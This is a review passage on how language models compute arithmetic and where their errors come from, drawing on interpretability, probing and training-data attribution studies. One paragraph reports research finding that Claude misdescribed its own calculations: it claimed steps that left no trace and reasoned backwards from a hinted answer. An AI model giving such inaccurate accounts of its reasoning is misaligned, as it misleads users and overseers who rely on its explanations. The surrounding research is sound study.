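$$E = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{P^*(38) - P(38)}{P(38)} + \frac{P(158) - P^*(158)}{P^*(158)}\right],$$

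where $P$ is a probability before the replacement and $P^*$ the probability after it. Researchers can also knock a part out by setting its activation to zero or to its average.

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one fact, such as the answer to a sum, from the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain that fact, but not that the model uses it. The "logit lens" needs no training and applies the model's final step to a middle layer, which gives the token the model would favour if it stopped there.

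### A bag of simple patterns

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) applied these methods to Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. The models had to give the answer straight after the equals sign, and every number was a single token. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the last position. Neurons in the second half of the network then raised the score of the right answer. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's behaviour.

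Each of these neurons tended to respond to a simple pattern. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded when a number was even, when it had certain digits in certain places, or when the two numbers were equal. The team calls these patterns heuristics. No single heuristic determines the answer, but the right answer fits more of them than any other number does.

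The next table shows a worked example for 226 − 68, using three patterns and made-up scores. The first pattern is modelled on the real neuron. It gives 168 a slightly higher score than 158 because 158 is near the edge of its range. The probabilities come from a softmax at temperature 1 over these four candidates only.

| Pattern | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
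| Result between 130 and 160 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Total score | 4.5 | 3.3 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| Probability | 11% | 3% | 67% | 18% |
| Probability if the second pattern fails to respond | 7% | 2% | 41% | 50% |

If all three patterns respond, 158 is by far the most likely answer. If the second one fails on this sum, 168 becomes slightly more likely than 158. Greedy decoding will then always return 168, and so will a large enough majority vote, although a single random sample will still be right 41% of the time. The error occurs because the patterns together give slightly too little support to the right number, not because the model has a broken rule or has memorised a false sum.

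Nikankin and colleagues found some evidence that real errors arise this way. They compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more matching neurons on average, so a shortage of patterns doesn't explain the errors. But those neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support. Both the difference and the sample were small. The team also didn't report how far ahead of the right answers the wrong ones were, which determines whether asking again would help.

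The evidence that the patterns produce correct answers is stronger. When the team knocked out all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on sums that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy fell less on sums that didn't fit it. Knocking out neurons from several patterns that fit a particular sum lowered accuracy much more than knocking out the same number from patterns that didn't fit it.

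I would put less weight on the team's figure that 91% of the important neurons match a known pattern.

A neuron counted as matching a pattern if the pattern fitted at least 60% of the sums that activated the neuron most strongly. For a broad pattern such as "the first number is even", an unrelated neuron would score about 50% by chance.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a large collection of memorised rules rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers. There is good evidence against memorised answers, since each neuron covers many different sums. Whether the rules count as an algorithm is partly a matter of definition. Llama3-8B's rules are not fully reliable, but if they always gave the exact last digit and the size to within a few units, together they would produce the right answer every time, and most people would call that a method.

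The team also tested Pythia-6.9B at several points in its training. Knocking out 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every point, so the team found no sign that the model had first relied on stored sums and later switched to patterns. But the earliest version they tested had already completed 23,000 of the 143,000 training steps and could do arithmetic well.

### Rough size and exact last digit

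Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports a similar division of labour in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model. When the model adds 36 and 59 without writing any steps, one path through the network estimates the size of the answer while another works out the last digit.

On the first path, the network combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. On the second, it combines a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. The number ending in 5 that is closest to 92 is 95, the correct answer. The second path works like a memorised addition table for single digits, which is also how most people add 6 and 9. Unusually, the model doesn't carry the 1, but gets the tens digit from the rough estimate.

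The researchers tested whether these paths produce the answer by interfering with them. When they suppressed the signal for a first number ending in 6, the model answered 98, which is still about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. When they suppressed the signal for the 9, the model answered 91. That result has no similarly simple explanation, so the account is incomplete even for this one sum.

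The table entry for 6 and 9 was also active in text that contained no written sum. In one academic citation, it helped the model predict 1995 as the publication year of volume 36 of a journal whose numbering implied a starting point of 1959. When the researchers replaced the entry with the one for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. This is good evidence of generalisation, because a model that had only memorised sums as text would be unlikely to use the same component in a citation.

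When asked how it got 95, Claude described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations written by people, but had to develop its own way of doing the arithmetic. A model's account of how it reached a wrong answer may be equally unreliable. If Claude had answered 85 and then said it forgot to carry the 1, its explanation would be little evidence of what had happened in the network.

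### Numbers on a helix

A third group started from how models represent numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the activations for a number $a$ are close to a combination of a straight line and several circles:

$$\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right], \qquad T = 2, 5, 10, 100,$$

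with one cosine and one sine for each value of $T$. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and this is a helix with four circles instead of one.

Each circle works like a clock face with $T$ hours. On the ten-hour clock, 36 points to 6 and 59 points to 9. Turning the hand 9 hours on from 6 takes it past the top to 5, which is the last digit of 36 + 59 = 95. The two-hour clock shows whether a number is odd or even, and the hundred-hour clock gives its last two digits. Kantamneni and Tegmark argue that the models add by turning the hands of these clocks.

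In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers to the last position. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 build the representation of the sum, and neurons in later layers turn it into scores for the possible answers. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's real activations with values calculated from the helix. These values recovered most of the effect of the real activations, far more than values from a polynomial with the same number of terms. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect, so the formula's flexibility alone doesn't explain the result.

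They did not determine how the neurons combine two helices into one. The natural candidate is the trigonometric identity $\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b$, but they could not isolate that calculation in the network. The evidence was weaker for Llama3.1-8B, which may also use other methods.

The circles may help because the network represents numbers imprecisely. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that a straight line fitted GPT-J's representations of numbers almost perfectly ($R^2$ = 0.997). But when they added numbers along that line, they got fewer than 20% of the sums below 100 right, whereas GPT-J got more than 80% right. A small error in position on the line changes the answer, while a circle with only two or ten positions can tolerate a larger error.

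GPT-J got 19.5% of the 10,000 sums wrong. When its wrong answer was a number, it was 10 too low in 45.7% of cases and 10 too high in 27.9%. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no significant sign that answers 10 too low were especially common when the last digits added up to 10 or more, as they should be if the cause were a failure to carry. For example, leaving out the carry in 47 + 38 gives 75 instead of 85.

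They suggest that the fault lies in the final step, where the network turns the helix into scores. Numbers that differ by 10 share the same position on the two-, five- and ten-hour clocks, so only the hundred-hour clock and the line can separate them. GPT-J's scores accordingly had peaks ten apart. The scores also tended to be higher for smaller numbers, which would explain why its answers were more often too low than too high. In the made-up example of 158 and 168, there is likewise strong agreement on the last digit but weak evidence about the size.

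The helix and the bag of patterns are probably two descriptions of much the same thing. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 is using the ten-hour clock, and one that responds to a range of results could be using the hundred-hour clock or the line. Claude's two paths also fit this view. Neurons that respond to particular leading digits fit it less well, and Nikankin and colleagues regard circular representations as only part of the mechanism. In April 2026, *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* still described a unified account of how models do arithmetic as an open problem.

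### Remembering false sums

None of these models had memorised a wrong answer that could interfere with its calculation. *Reason to Rote* deliberately created this conflict by training a small four-layer model from scratch on 40,000 sums of two four-digit numbers, 5% of which had false answers with every digit wrong. To fit its training data, the model had to memorise these 2,000 false answers while learning to add.

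The model learned to add before it memorised the false answers. After 4,000 training steps, it gave the correct answers to nearly all the falsely labelled sums, though it had never seen them. It began to give the false answers only after about 5,000 steps. By the end of training, it reproduced nearly all the false answers and still added new pairs of numbers almost perfectly.

The researchers then used the logit lens to see which first digit each layer favoured on the false sums. At the second-to-last layer, the model favoured the correct digit about half the time and the false one only about 10% of the time. At the last layer, it favoured the false digit almost every time. The model was often still calculating the right answer and then replacing it. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the model usually completed the sum correctly.

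For example, the model had memorised 6108 as the answer to 3536 + 4028, instead of 7564. The neuron that mattered most for this false answer normally responded to totals between 2,000 and 4,000 or between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation on this problem fell from 2.07 before the model memorised the false answer to 0.18 afterwards, while its response to most other problems hardly changed. The model had stored the false answer as small exceptions in the patterns it used for adding. When the researchers restored the earlier activations, the model largely lost the false answers but still added correctly.

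A model can therefore give a memorised wrong answer even when it has a method for finding the right one. The correct answer can be present in the middle layers when the model outputs the wrong one. Something similar might happen when a model gives the old answer to the altered sheep riddle, though no experiment has shown this.

The model went through its training data about 600 times, and began to reproduce the false answers only after seeing each false sum roughly 250 times. Larger models can memorise text after fewer repetitions, but few false sums on the web are likely to recur that often. The experiment shows how a network can store a false answer, but gives little evidence of how many everyday mistakes have this cause.

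### Planning a word problem

Solving a word problem also requires choosing what to calculate. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with a small GPT-2-type model trained from scratch only on computer-generated problems. In a very simple example, X is 3 + 2, E is 3 more than X, Y is 2 more than X, and the question asks for Y. The solution requires calculating X and Y but not E. The problems in the study describe quantities such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, with the sentences in random order. Numbers wrap around to 0 at 23, which keeps the arithmetic easy.

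The model trained on problems whose solutions took up to 21 operations, and none of the test problems shared a solution pattern with them. It solved more than 99% of new problems of that length and 84% of problems that needed 32 operations. It couldn't have done this by recalling solution patterns, so it had learned a fairly general method.

Ye and colleagues used probes to find out what information the model had at each point. They cut the text off, added the name of a quantity, and trained a classifier to predict from the last layer whether the solution needed that quantity. The only change they made to the model's parameters was a small adjustment to how it took in the added text. The same procedure worked much worse on a network with random parameters, so most of the information must have come from the model's training.

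At the end of the question, before the model began its solution, the probe detected whether a quantity was needed. Its accuracy was 99.6% on 21-operation problems and 95.5% on 32-operation problems. Another probe detected whether a quantity was both needed and ready to be calculated next. Always answering "no" would be right 92% of the time, but this probe also identified at least 90% of the "yes" cases. The model was evidently planning its solution before it started to write.

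The probes also showed where the model's plan was wrong. When the researchers asked a new question about an existing problem, the model sometimes calculated quantities it didn't need. In the harder set of problems, the probe had classified 76% to 83% of these quantities as needed before the solution began. Across all quantities, the probe was wrong only about 10% of the time. This is the evidence that some mistakes can be detected before the model writes the first word of its solution. But these mistakes were only unnecessary steps, and the solutions still reached the right answer.

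For wrong answers, the researchers looked at the first quantity the model tried to calculate when it shouldn't have. On the harder problems, just before the model wrote that step, the probe classified the quantity as needed and ready in 53% to 59% of cases, whereas its error rate over all quantities was below 2%. So in more than half of these failures, the wrong choice was already present in the network's activations. In the others, the probe classified the quantity correctly, but the model still wrote the wrong step.

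Ye and colleagues call many of the errors systematic, meaning they come from the model's internal state and not from random choices made as it generates text. They didn't ask each question many times, so they didn't test whether the wrong answer was also the most common one. Their test of beam search gives some evidence on this. Beam search keeps several partial solutions and looks for the most probable complete one, which should remove many errors caused by random sampling. On 4,096 problems with 32 operations, a search that kept four partial solutions produced 695 of these wrong steps, compared with 671 for a search that kept one.

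Some failures were related to the network's depth. A wide model with four layers solved 27% of the 32-operation problems, while a 20-layer model about half its size solved 87%. The probes suggested that later layers compute dependencies further from the question, so a shallow network may have too few layers to compute all the dependencies in a long problem. It would then lack a procedure for long problems despite having a sound one for short problems.

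A probe like this could in principle warn a user before a model makes a mistake. But to train it, researchers need many problems for which they already know every correct step. Those steps are easy to get for computer-generated problems and much harder to get for ordinary questions.

### From short sums to long reasoning

Most of this work covers single-step arithmetic on numbers that fit in one token. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) still used only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for its arithmetic experiments, because the other models it studied split most two- and three-digit numbers into several tokens. Nikankin and colleagues warn that models that process numbers one digit at a time may work differently. Such a model has to produce each digit separately and compute each carry.

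In short sums, Claude uses a rough estimate of the whole answer in place of a carry. Such an estimate also can't determine the middle digits of a 100-digit sum, so long sums must require more than the mechanisms found in short ones.

Nikankin and colleagues used only sums that the model got right to locate the important parts of the network, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did the same in their patching experiments. This makes it clearer how the models add, but the evidence about their errors comes from smaller follow-up tests.

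Models that reason at length can avoid some of these problems by writing down each step. This turns a long addition into a series of short ones, for which the patterns are reliable. Ye and colleagues note that a model also needs fewer layers for planning if it writes the planning out. The mechanisms for single steps may still operate within each written step. If so, some errors would come from carrying out a step and others from choosing the wrong one, but nobody has traced a long chain of reasoning in enough detail to measure the proportions.

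Anthropic's method captured only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and a person needed several hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words. The chains of thought in current models run to thousands of words. They can also misdescribe the calculation. The researchers could see Claude working out the square root of 64 when it had to find the square root of 0.64, but when it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation they found no trace of. Given a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that led there. The method could have missed a real calculation, so the lack of a trace is weaker evidence of a false account than seeing the model work backwards.

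The findings may also depend on model size. *Reason to Rote* found the same correct calculation followed by late replacement in a model with 500 million parameters, and Nikankin and colleagues found similar patterns in one with 70 billion. This makes it less likely that the findings apply only to tiny networks. However, the strongest models of late 2026 can add most pairs of 1,000-digit numbers when they reason, and no published circuit explains how they keep track of their place over that many steps.

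## Tracing answers to the training text

If wrong answers come from memorised text, researchers should be able to find that text in the training data. Most companies keep this data secret, so studies that look for it either use models with public training data or are done by researchers inside a company. Some studies count how often a number appears in the data, while others estimate how much each document affects an answer.

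### How often a number appears

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) asked GPT-J to add and multiply pairs of numbers, one below 100 and the other from 1 to 50. They compared its accuracy with how often each number appears in the Pile, the 800-gigabyte collection of English text the model learned from.

The effect of frequency was measured as accuracy on problems whose first number was among the most common tenth, minus accuracy on those whose first number was among the rarest tenth. With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of multiplication problems right, with a gap of 78 percentage points, and 88% of addition problems right, with a gap of 17 points. It was over 20 points more accurate at multiplying 24 than 23, though the two numbers are almost the same size.

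The team did not claim that frequency caused the gap, and warned that other factors might explain it. Small and round numbers are common in text and also easy to multiply. Even 24 and 23 differ in more than frequency, since 24 has many factors and 23 is prime.

When the team ranked problems by how often the first number appears within five words of the correct answer, the gap for multiplication grew to 90 points. That is closer to what we would expect from memorised answers, but small products are the easiest to work out and probably also appear near their factors most often.

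As with the rare number bases, frequency could also matter because it gives a model more practice at calculating. When GPT-J converted decades to years, which only requires putting a 0 on the end, it got 99.6% right with eight solved examples, and the gap disappeared. Frequency seems to have mattered less when the method was easy to learn.

The study shows which arithmetic questions GPT-J tended to get wrong, but not why it gave a particular wrong answer. To find out why, the team would have had to check whether the wrong answers to 23 × 18, for instance, often appear near 23 in the Pile. GPT-J is also a very old model.

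### Which documents affect an answer

A training document can affect a model's answer without containing that answer. The most reliable way to measure the effect is to remove the document, retrain the model from the start and see how the answer's probability changes. This is infeasible for millions of documents, so Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used influence functions, which estimate the change without retraining, in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

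Training on a document moves the model's parameters in the direction that makes the document more probable. Some direction would also make the answer more probable. If the two directions are similar, the document probably helped to produce the answer, and if they are opposed, it probably made the answer less likely. The estimate for a document $x$ is

$$I(x) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{T}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(x, \theta),$$

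where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $f$ is the log-probability of the answer and $L$ is the model's prediction error on the document. The gradients $\nabla f$ and $\nabla L$ point in the directions in which these two quantities rise fastest. The matrix $H$ describes how sharply the error on the whole training text changes in each direction, so dividing by it gives less weight to changes that the rest of the text would resist.

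The team studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. For each model, they ranked 5 million training documents by their influence on the answers to 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. One factual question was when the Beinecke Library opened. The reasoning questions were simple problems, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving a linear equation.

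The researchers then searched for the answer to each question in its 500 most influential documents. For the smaller model, they found the answer to 55% of the factual questions and 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, they found it for 30% of the factual questions and none of the reasoning questions.

The sample did contain answers to some of the reasoning questions. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, the researchers found the result of at least one step in documents outside the top 500.

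Documents that showed a method ranked much higher. The slope of a line through $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ is $(y_2 - y_1)/(x_2 - x_1)$. A document giving this method as a formula or as code was in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One of these documents was a JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line.

Documents that influenced one slope question also tended to influence the others, even though the numbers differed. This mostly wasn't true of control questions that looked similar but needed no reasoning, so similar wording can't explain most of the effect. Ruis and colleagues found that the layout of the written steps explained some of it.

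They conclude that the models learned procedures from many documents and applied them to new numbers. Their sample of the training text may have left out rare documents with a large influence. They consider this unlikely, because the models would hardly need rare documents for such simple arithmetic.

Text repeated across many documents is a bigger problem for the arithmetic questions. "7 − 4 = 3" must appear in so many places that no single copy has much influence, and a model could have memorised it from all of them together. This objection applies less to the slope results, because they are based on the documents that ranked highly.

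This is good evidence about right answers but shows much less about wrong ones, because the team chose reasoning tasks that the models got right at least 80% of the time. Applying the same method to wrong answers could show whether the most influential documents contain the wrong number, a method for a different problem, or nothing obviously related.

### One wrong token at a time

The most direct evidence on mistakes comes from Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time*. Their method, STIM, compares the model's preferences at single tokens in a chain of thought with word counts from the training text. They used the open model OLMo 2 13B and a searchable index of Dolma 1.7, which they describe as its training text.

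The model's tasks were to solve GSM8K word problems, calculate formulas taken from their solutions, count fruits in a list and capitalise book titles. Each task also had a rarer version, with changes such as larger numbers, binary numbers, unusual fruits, or an instruction to capitalise only the last word of a title. Accuracy on the word problems fell from 82% to 26% in the rarer version. The team used greedy decoding, so random sampling did not cause any of the errors.

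For each token, STIM takes the model's 20 most probable candidates for that position. It checks whether the candidates that the model preferred are also the ones that appear most often in the training text near certain other words. It does this in three ways:

- The local score uses the words immediately before the token. STIM finds the longest run of preceding words, $w$, that appears in the training text followed by the token the model wrote. It then counts how often each candidate follows $w$.
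- The mid-range score uses the model's own answer so far. STIM finds the shortest opening stretch of the answer that still leads the model to write the token, picks out the five words in it with the most effect, and counts how often each candidate appears with them.
- The long-range score does the same with the five words in the question that had the most effect.

Each score is a rank correlation $\rho$, which is 1 if the two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For the local score,

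$$\text{local} = \rho\big(P(x_i \mid p),\ f(w, x_i)\big), \qquad i = 1, \ldots, 20,$$

where $P(x_i \mid p)$ is the probability the model gives candidate $x_i$ after all the preceding text $p$, and $f(w, x_i)$ is how often the candidate follows $w$ in the training text.

In one example, the model miscounted a fruit called pitanga and wrote that it was "appearing 5 times". The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text. The local score was 0.81, while the mid-range score was 0.24 and the long-range score was 0.03, so STIM attributes the mistake to the local words.

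The team looked for wrong tokens in 200 wrong answers for each version of each task. A separate grading model, VersaPRM, picked out the first faulty step in each answer, and GPT-4o picked out the wrong tokens in that step. The next table shows the percentage of wrong tokens for which each score was the highest.

| Task | Version | Local | Mid-range | Long-range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word problems | Ordinary | 67.3 | 12.7 | 20.0 |
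| Word problems | Rare | 47.4 | 29.9 | 22.7 |
| Formulas | Ordinary | 51.7 | 18.6 | 29.7 |
| Formulas | Rare | 44.3 | 25.3 | 30.4 |
| Counting | Ordinary | 52.0 | 20.8 | 27.2 |
| Counting | Rare | 66.3 | 20.7 | 13.0 |
| Capitalising titles | Ordinary | 64.7 | 14.1 | 21.2 |
| Capitalising titles | Rare | 64.9 | 18.5 | 16.6 |

The table doesn't support Li and colleagues' claim that local memorisation causes up to 67% of wrong tokens. Each row adds up to 100% because STIM assigns every wrong token to whichever source has the highest score, even if all three scores are low. It has no category for mistakes unrelated to memorised text, so an ordinary slip in subtraction would also count towards one of the three columns.

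A high score doesn't prove memorisation either. Next-token training teaches a model which words tend to follow which, so the preferences of a model that works well should resemble the counts. Correct steps had higher scores than incorrect ones in the ordinary versions of the tasks, but lower scores in the rare versions. Li and colleagues take this reversal as a sign that the model falls back on patterns that don't fit when a question is unfamiliar.

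Their explanation is plausible, but the differences were small when they repeated the analysis on the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2. The average score was 0.392 for correct examples and 0.356 for wrong ones in the ordinary versions, and 0.443 and 0.468 in the rare versions.

The scores give some information about where mistakes are. Across all tasks, the highest-scoring token in a faulty step was wrong 31% of the time, compared with 14% for a token picked at random. For word problems, the figures were 46% and 16%.

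Random choice is easy to beat, though. In a step such as "Today Rick killed 3 × 3 = 9 wolves", the mistake is much more likely to be in a number than in "Rick" or "wolves". A rule that always picked the number after the equals sign might do as well as STIM, but the paper doesn't test such a rule.

The labels are also uncertain. Li and colleagues checked VersaPRM by counting how often GPT-4o found no wrong token in a step VersaPRM had marked as faulty. This happened at most 2.5% of the time. But they told GPT-4o in the prompt that the step was wrong and that it had to choose at least one token, so the low rate is weak evidence that VersaPRM's labels are correct.

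STIM provides evidence that familiar phrases contribute to some of OLMo 2's mistakes, but it can't show how many. A better test would be to train a second model without the suspect phrases and check whether the mistakes disappear.

### Memorising puzzles and learning to solve them

Researchers can be surer of what a model has seen if they supply the examples themselves. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) did this with puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie.

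Suppose Ava says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "We are both knaves". Ben can't be a knight, because a knight would never call himself a knave. So Ben is a knave, and Ava told the truth and is a knight. If Ben instead says "One of us is a knight and the other is a knave", then Ben is the knight and Ava is the knave. A model that had memorised the first puzzle without learning how to solve it would probably get the second one wrong.

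The team trained Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on up to 1,000 puzzles of each size, from two to eight people. They then altered the training puzzles slightly and measured memorisation with

$$\text{memorisation score} = \frac{\text{puzzles solved} - \text{puzzles also solved after the change}}{\text{all puzzles}}.$$

If a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles but only 40 of those 90 after a change, its score is 0.5. *Learned or Memorized?* warns that a drop after a small change can also mean that the model doesn't know enough to solve the new version. An unreliable method could also produce a drop, but a model that solves each original and each altered puzzle independently with probability $p$ has an expected score of only $p(1-p)$, which is at most 0.25. The models scored around 0.5 on the eight-person training puzzles, so they had clearly memorised many of them.

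The models had also learned to solve new puzzles. Training on puzzles of one size generally improved accuracy on other sizes. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with only the answers, GPT-4o-mini solved 52% of new eight-person puzzles, compared with almost none before. It also solved about 90% of puzzles with four or five people. There are about 10²⁴ possible eight-person puzzles, so the model can't have done this by recalling answers.

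As Llama3-8B memorised more training puzzles, it also became more likely to solve the altered version of a puzzle it had got right. Memorisation and a general method therefore developed together. Features such as wording and length predicted with only moderate accuracy which puzzles a model would solve in their original form but not in an altered one.

In another experiment, the researchers trained Llama3-8B on puzzles that all had wrong answers. It still got better at new puzzles, probably because many of the wrong answers identified some of the people correctly. GPT-4o-mini improved when no more than half of the answers were wrong, but not when all of them were. As with the false sums in *Reason to Rote*, a model could still learn a general method when some of its training answers were wrong.

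The trained models did worst when the puzzle reversed the usual roles so that knights always lie. Their accuracy fell almost to zero, perhaps because they kept treating knights as truthful. Chang and Bergen (2023), in *Language Model Behavior*, would class this as over-generalisation, in which a model applies a learned pattern where it doesn't belong. This result is probably the study's clearest case of familiar text leading to wrong answers, and a model could make the mistake without having memorised any particular puzzle.

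### Errors from error-free text

A model can also make mistakes that have no source in its training text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that, under certain conditions, a model must produce some false statements even if all its training text is true.

A perfect memoriser trained on error-free text would never produce a false statement, but it would give no probability to the many true sentences missing from that text. A useful model has to give some probability to unseen text, and if it can't distinguish true unseen statements from false ones, some of that probability will go to false ones.

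Kalai and colleagues make this precise by turning the model into a judge of whether statements are valid. Half of the statements come from the true text, and half are errors chosen at random. The model accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of possible errors. If $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, the rate at which the model generates errors satisfies

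$$\text{error rate} \geq 2 \times (\text{misjudged share}) - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ measures calibration by comparing the probability the model assigns to the statements it accepts with the probability of those statements in the true text. Ordinary next-token training tends to keep $\delta$ small. A model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones will misclassify about half of them, so when errors greatly outnumber valid statements, nearly everything it generates will be false.

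Birthdays are a good example, because knowing one person's birthday doesn't help with anyone else's. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The reason comes from a method that Alan Turing devised for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species seen only once, the chance that the next bird is a new species is about 20%. In the same way, facts seen once indicate how many more facts the model has never seen. The full bound, which holds with at least 99% probability, is

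$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta,$$

where $s$ is the share of the $N$ training examples whose question appears only once with an answer, and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). With $s$ = 0.20 and 100 million examples, the error rate is at least 18% minus $\delta$. With 1 million examples, the guarantee falls to about 8%, and with 10,000 it disappears.

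Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) that did not include questions or the option of answering "I don't know". *Innovation* (2026) points out that the earlier version's basic bound guarantees nothing once the training text is too large compared with the number of unseen statements.

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Searching the training text for those dates would probably not explain the mistake, because the model likely never learned the right date, and a majority vote over its answers wouldn't correct it either.

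Arithmetic is different because sums follow a pattern, so a model that has learned to add can get new ones right. The formula for facts seen once assumes each answer is random and unrelated to the others, so it doesn't apply to sums. The more general inequality still applies, but it predicts many errors only if the model is bad at telling right sums from wrong ones, which depends on the methods it has learned.

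Kalai and colleagues call this second source of error a poor model. Their simplest example is an old type of language model that predicts each word from only the previous two. After "out of", it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind", because the word "she" or "he" is too far back. If both are equally common, it must be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on.

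In a more recent example, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten tries at counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and correctly found one. The two models probably had similar training text, so missing information is unlikely to explain V3's mistake.

Mistakes are avoidable despite the proof. A system with a calculator and a fixed list of known answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong. But most tests give no credit for that reply, so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores higher on average. Kalai and colleagues argue that this encourages developers to build models that guess. The same incentive could lead a model to write a plausible number when it can't do a sum.

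### Answers that no text contained

Models can also give correct answers that appeared in no training text. The best-known example is the unit distance problem. In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The best arrangement known, based on a square grid, gave about $n^{1 + C/\log\log n}$ pairs for some constant $C$. The term $C/\log\log n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better.

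In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. Its proof, which outside mathematicians checked, shows that for infinitely many values of $n$ there are arrangements with at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, for some fixed $\delta > 0$. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. The model was general-purpose, with no special training for this problem.

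Recall can't explain this result. Most mathematicians had believed the opposite for decades, so a model that followed what people had written about the problem would have tried to prove Erdős right.

Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the proof used existing tools, although nobody seems to have applied them to this kind of problem before. The tools came from algebraic number theory, which is far from plane geometry. In both this proof and the slope problems studied by Ruis and colleagues, a model applied a known method to a new case, but for the proof the model first had to recognise that the method was relevant.

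On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, which means that certain polynomials are easy to define but can't be calculated with a reasonable number of additions and multiplications. In *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, miho (2026) describes the proofs as independent and the question as 47 years old.

Both proofs have versions that a computer can check. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps, which would be surprising if both models had recalled the same unpublished argument. 张 also quotes a Cambridge researcher who thinks the work goes far beyond earlier mathematical techniques.

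These results rule out recall as a general explanation of how models get things right. They don't show why models get things wrong, because the companies published the attempts that succeeded. Failed attempts at the Erdős problem would tell us more about errors. If the model tried to prove the conjecture in most of them, the familiar view probably misled it. If it started on the right construction and then made an algebra mistake, a slip would be the better explanation.
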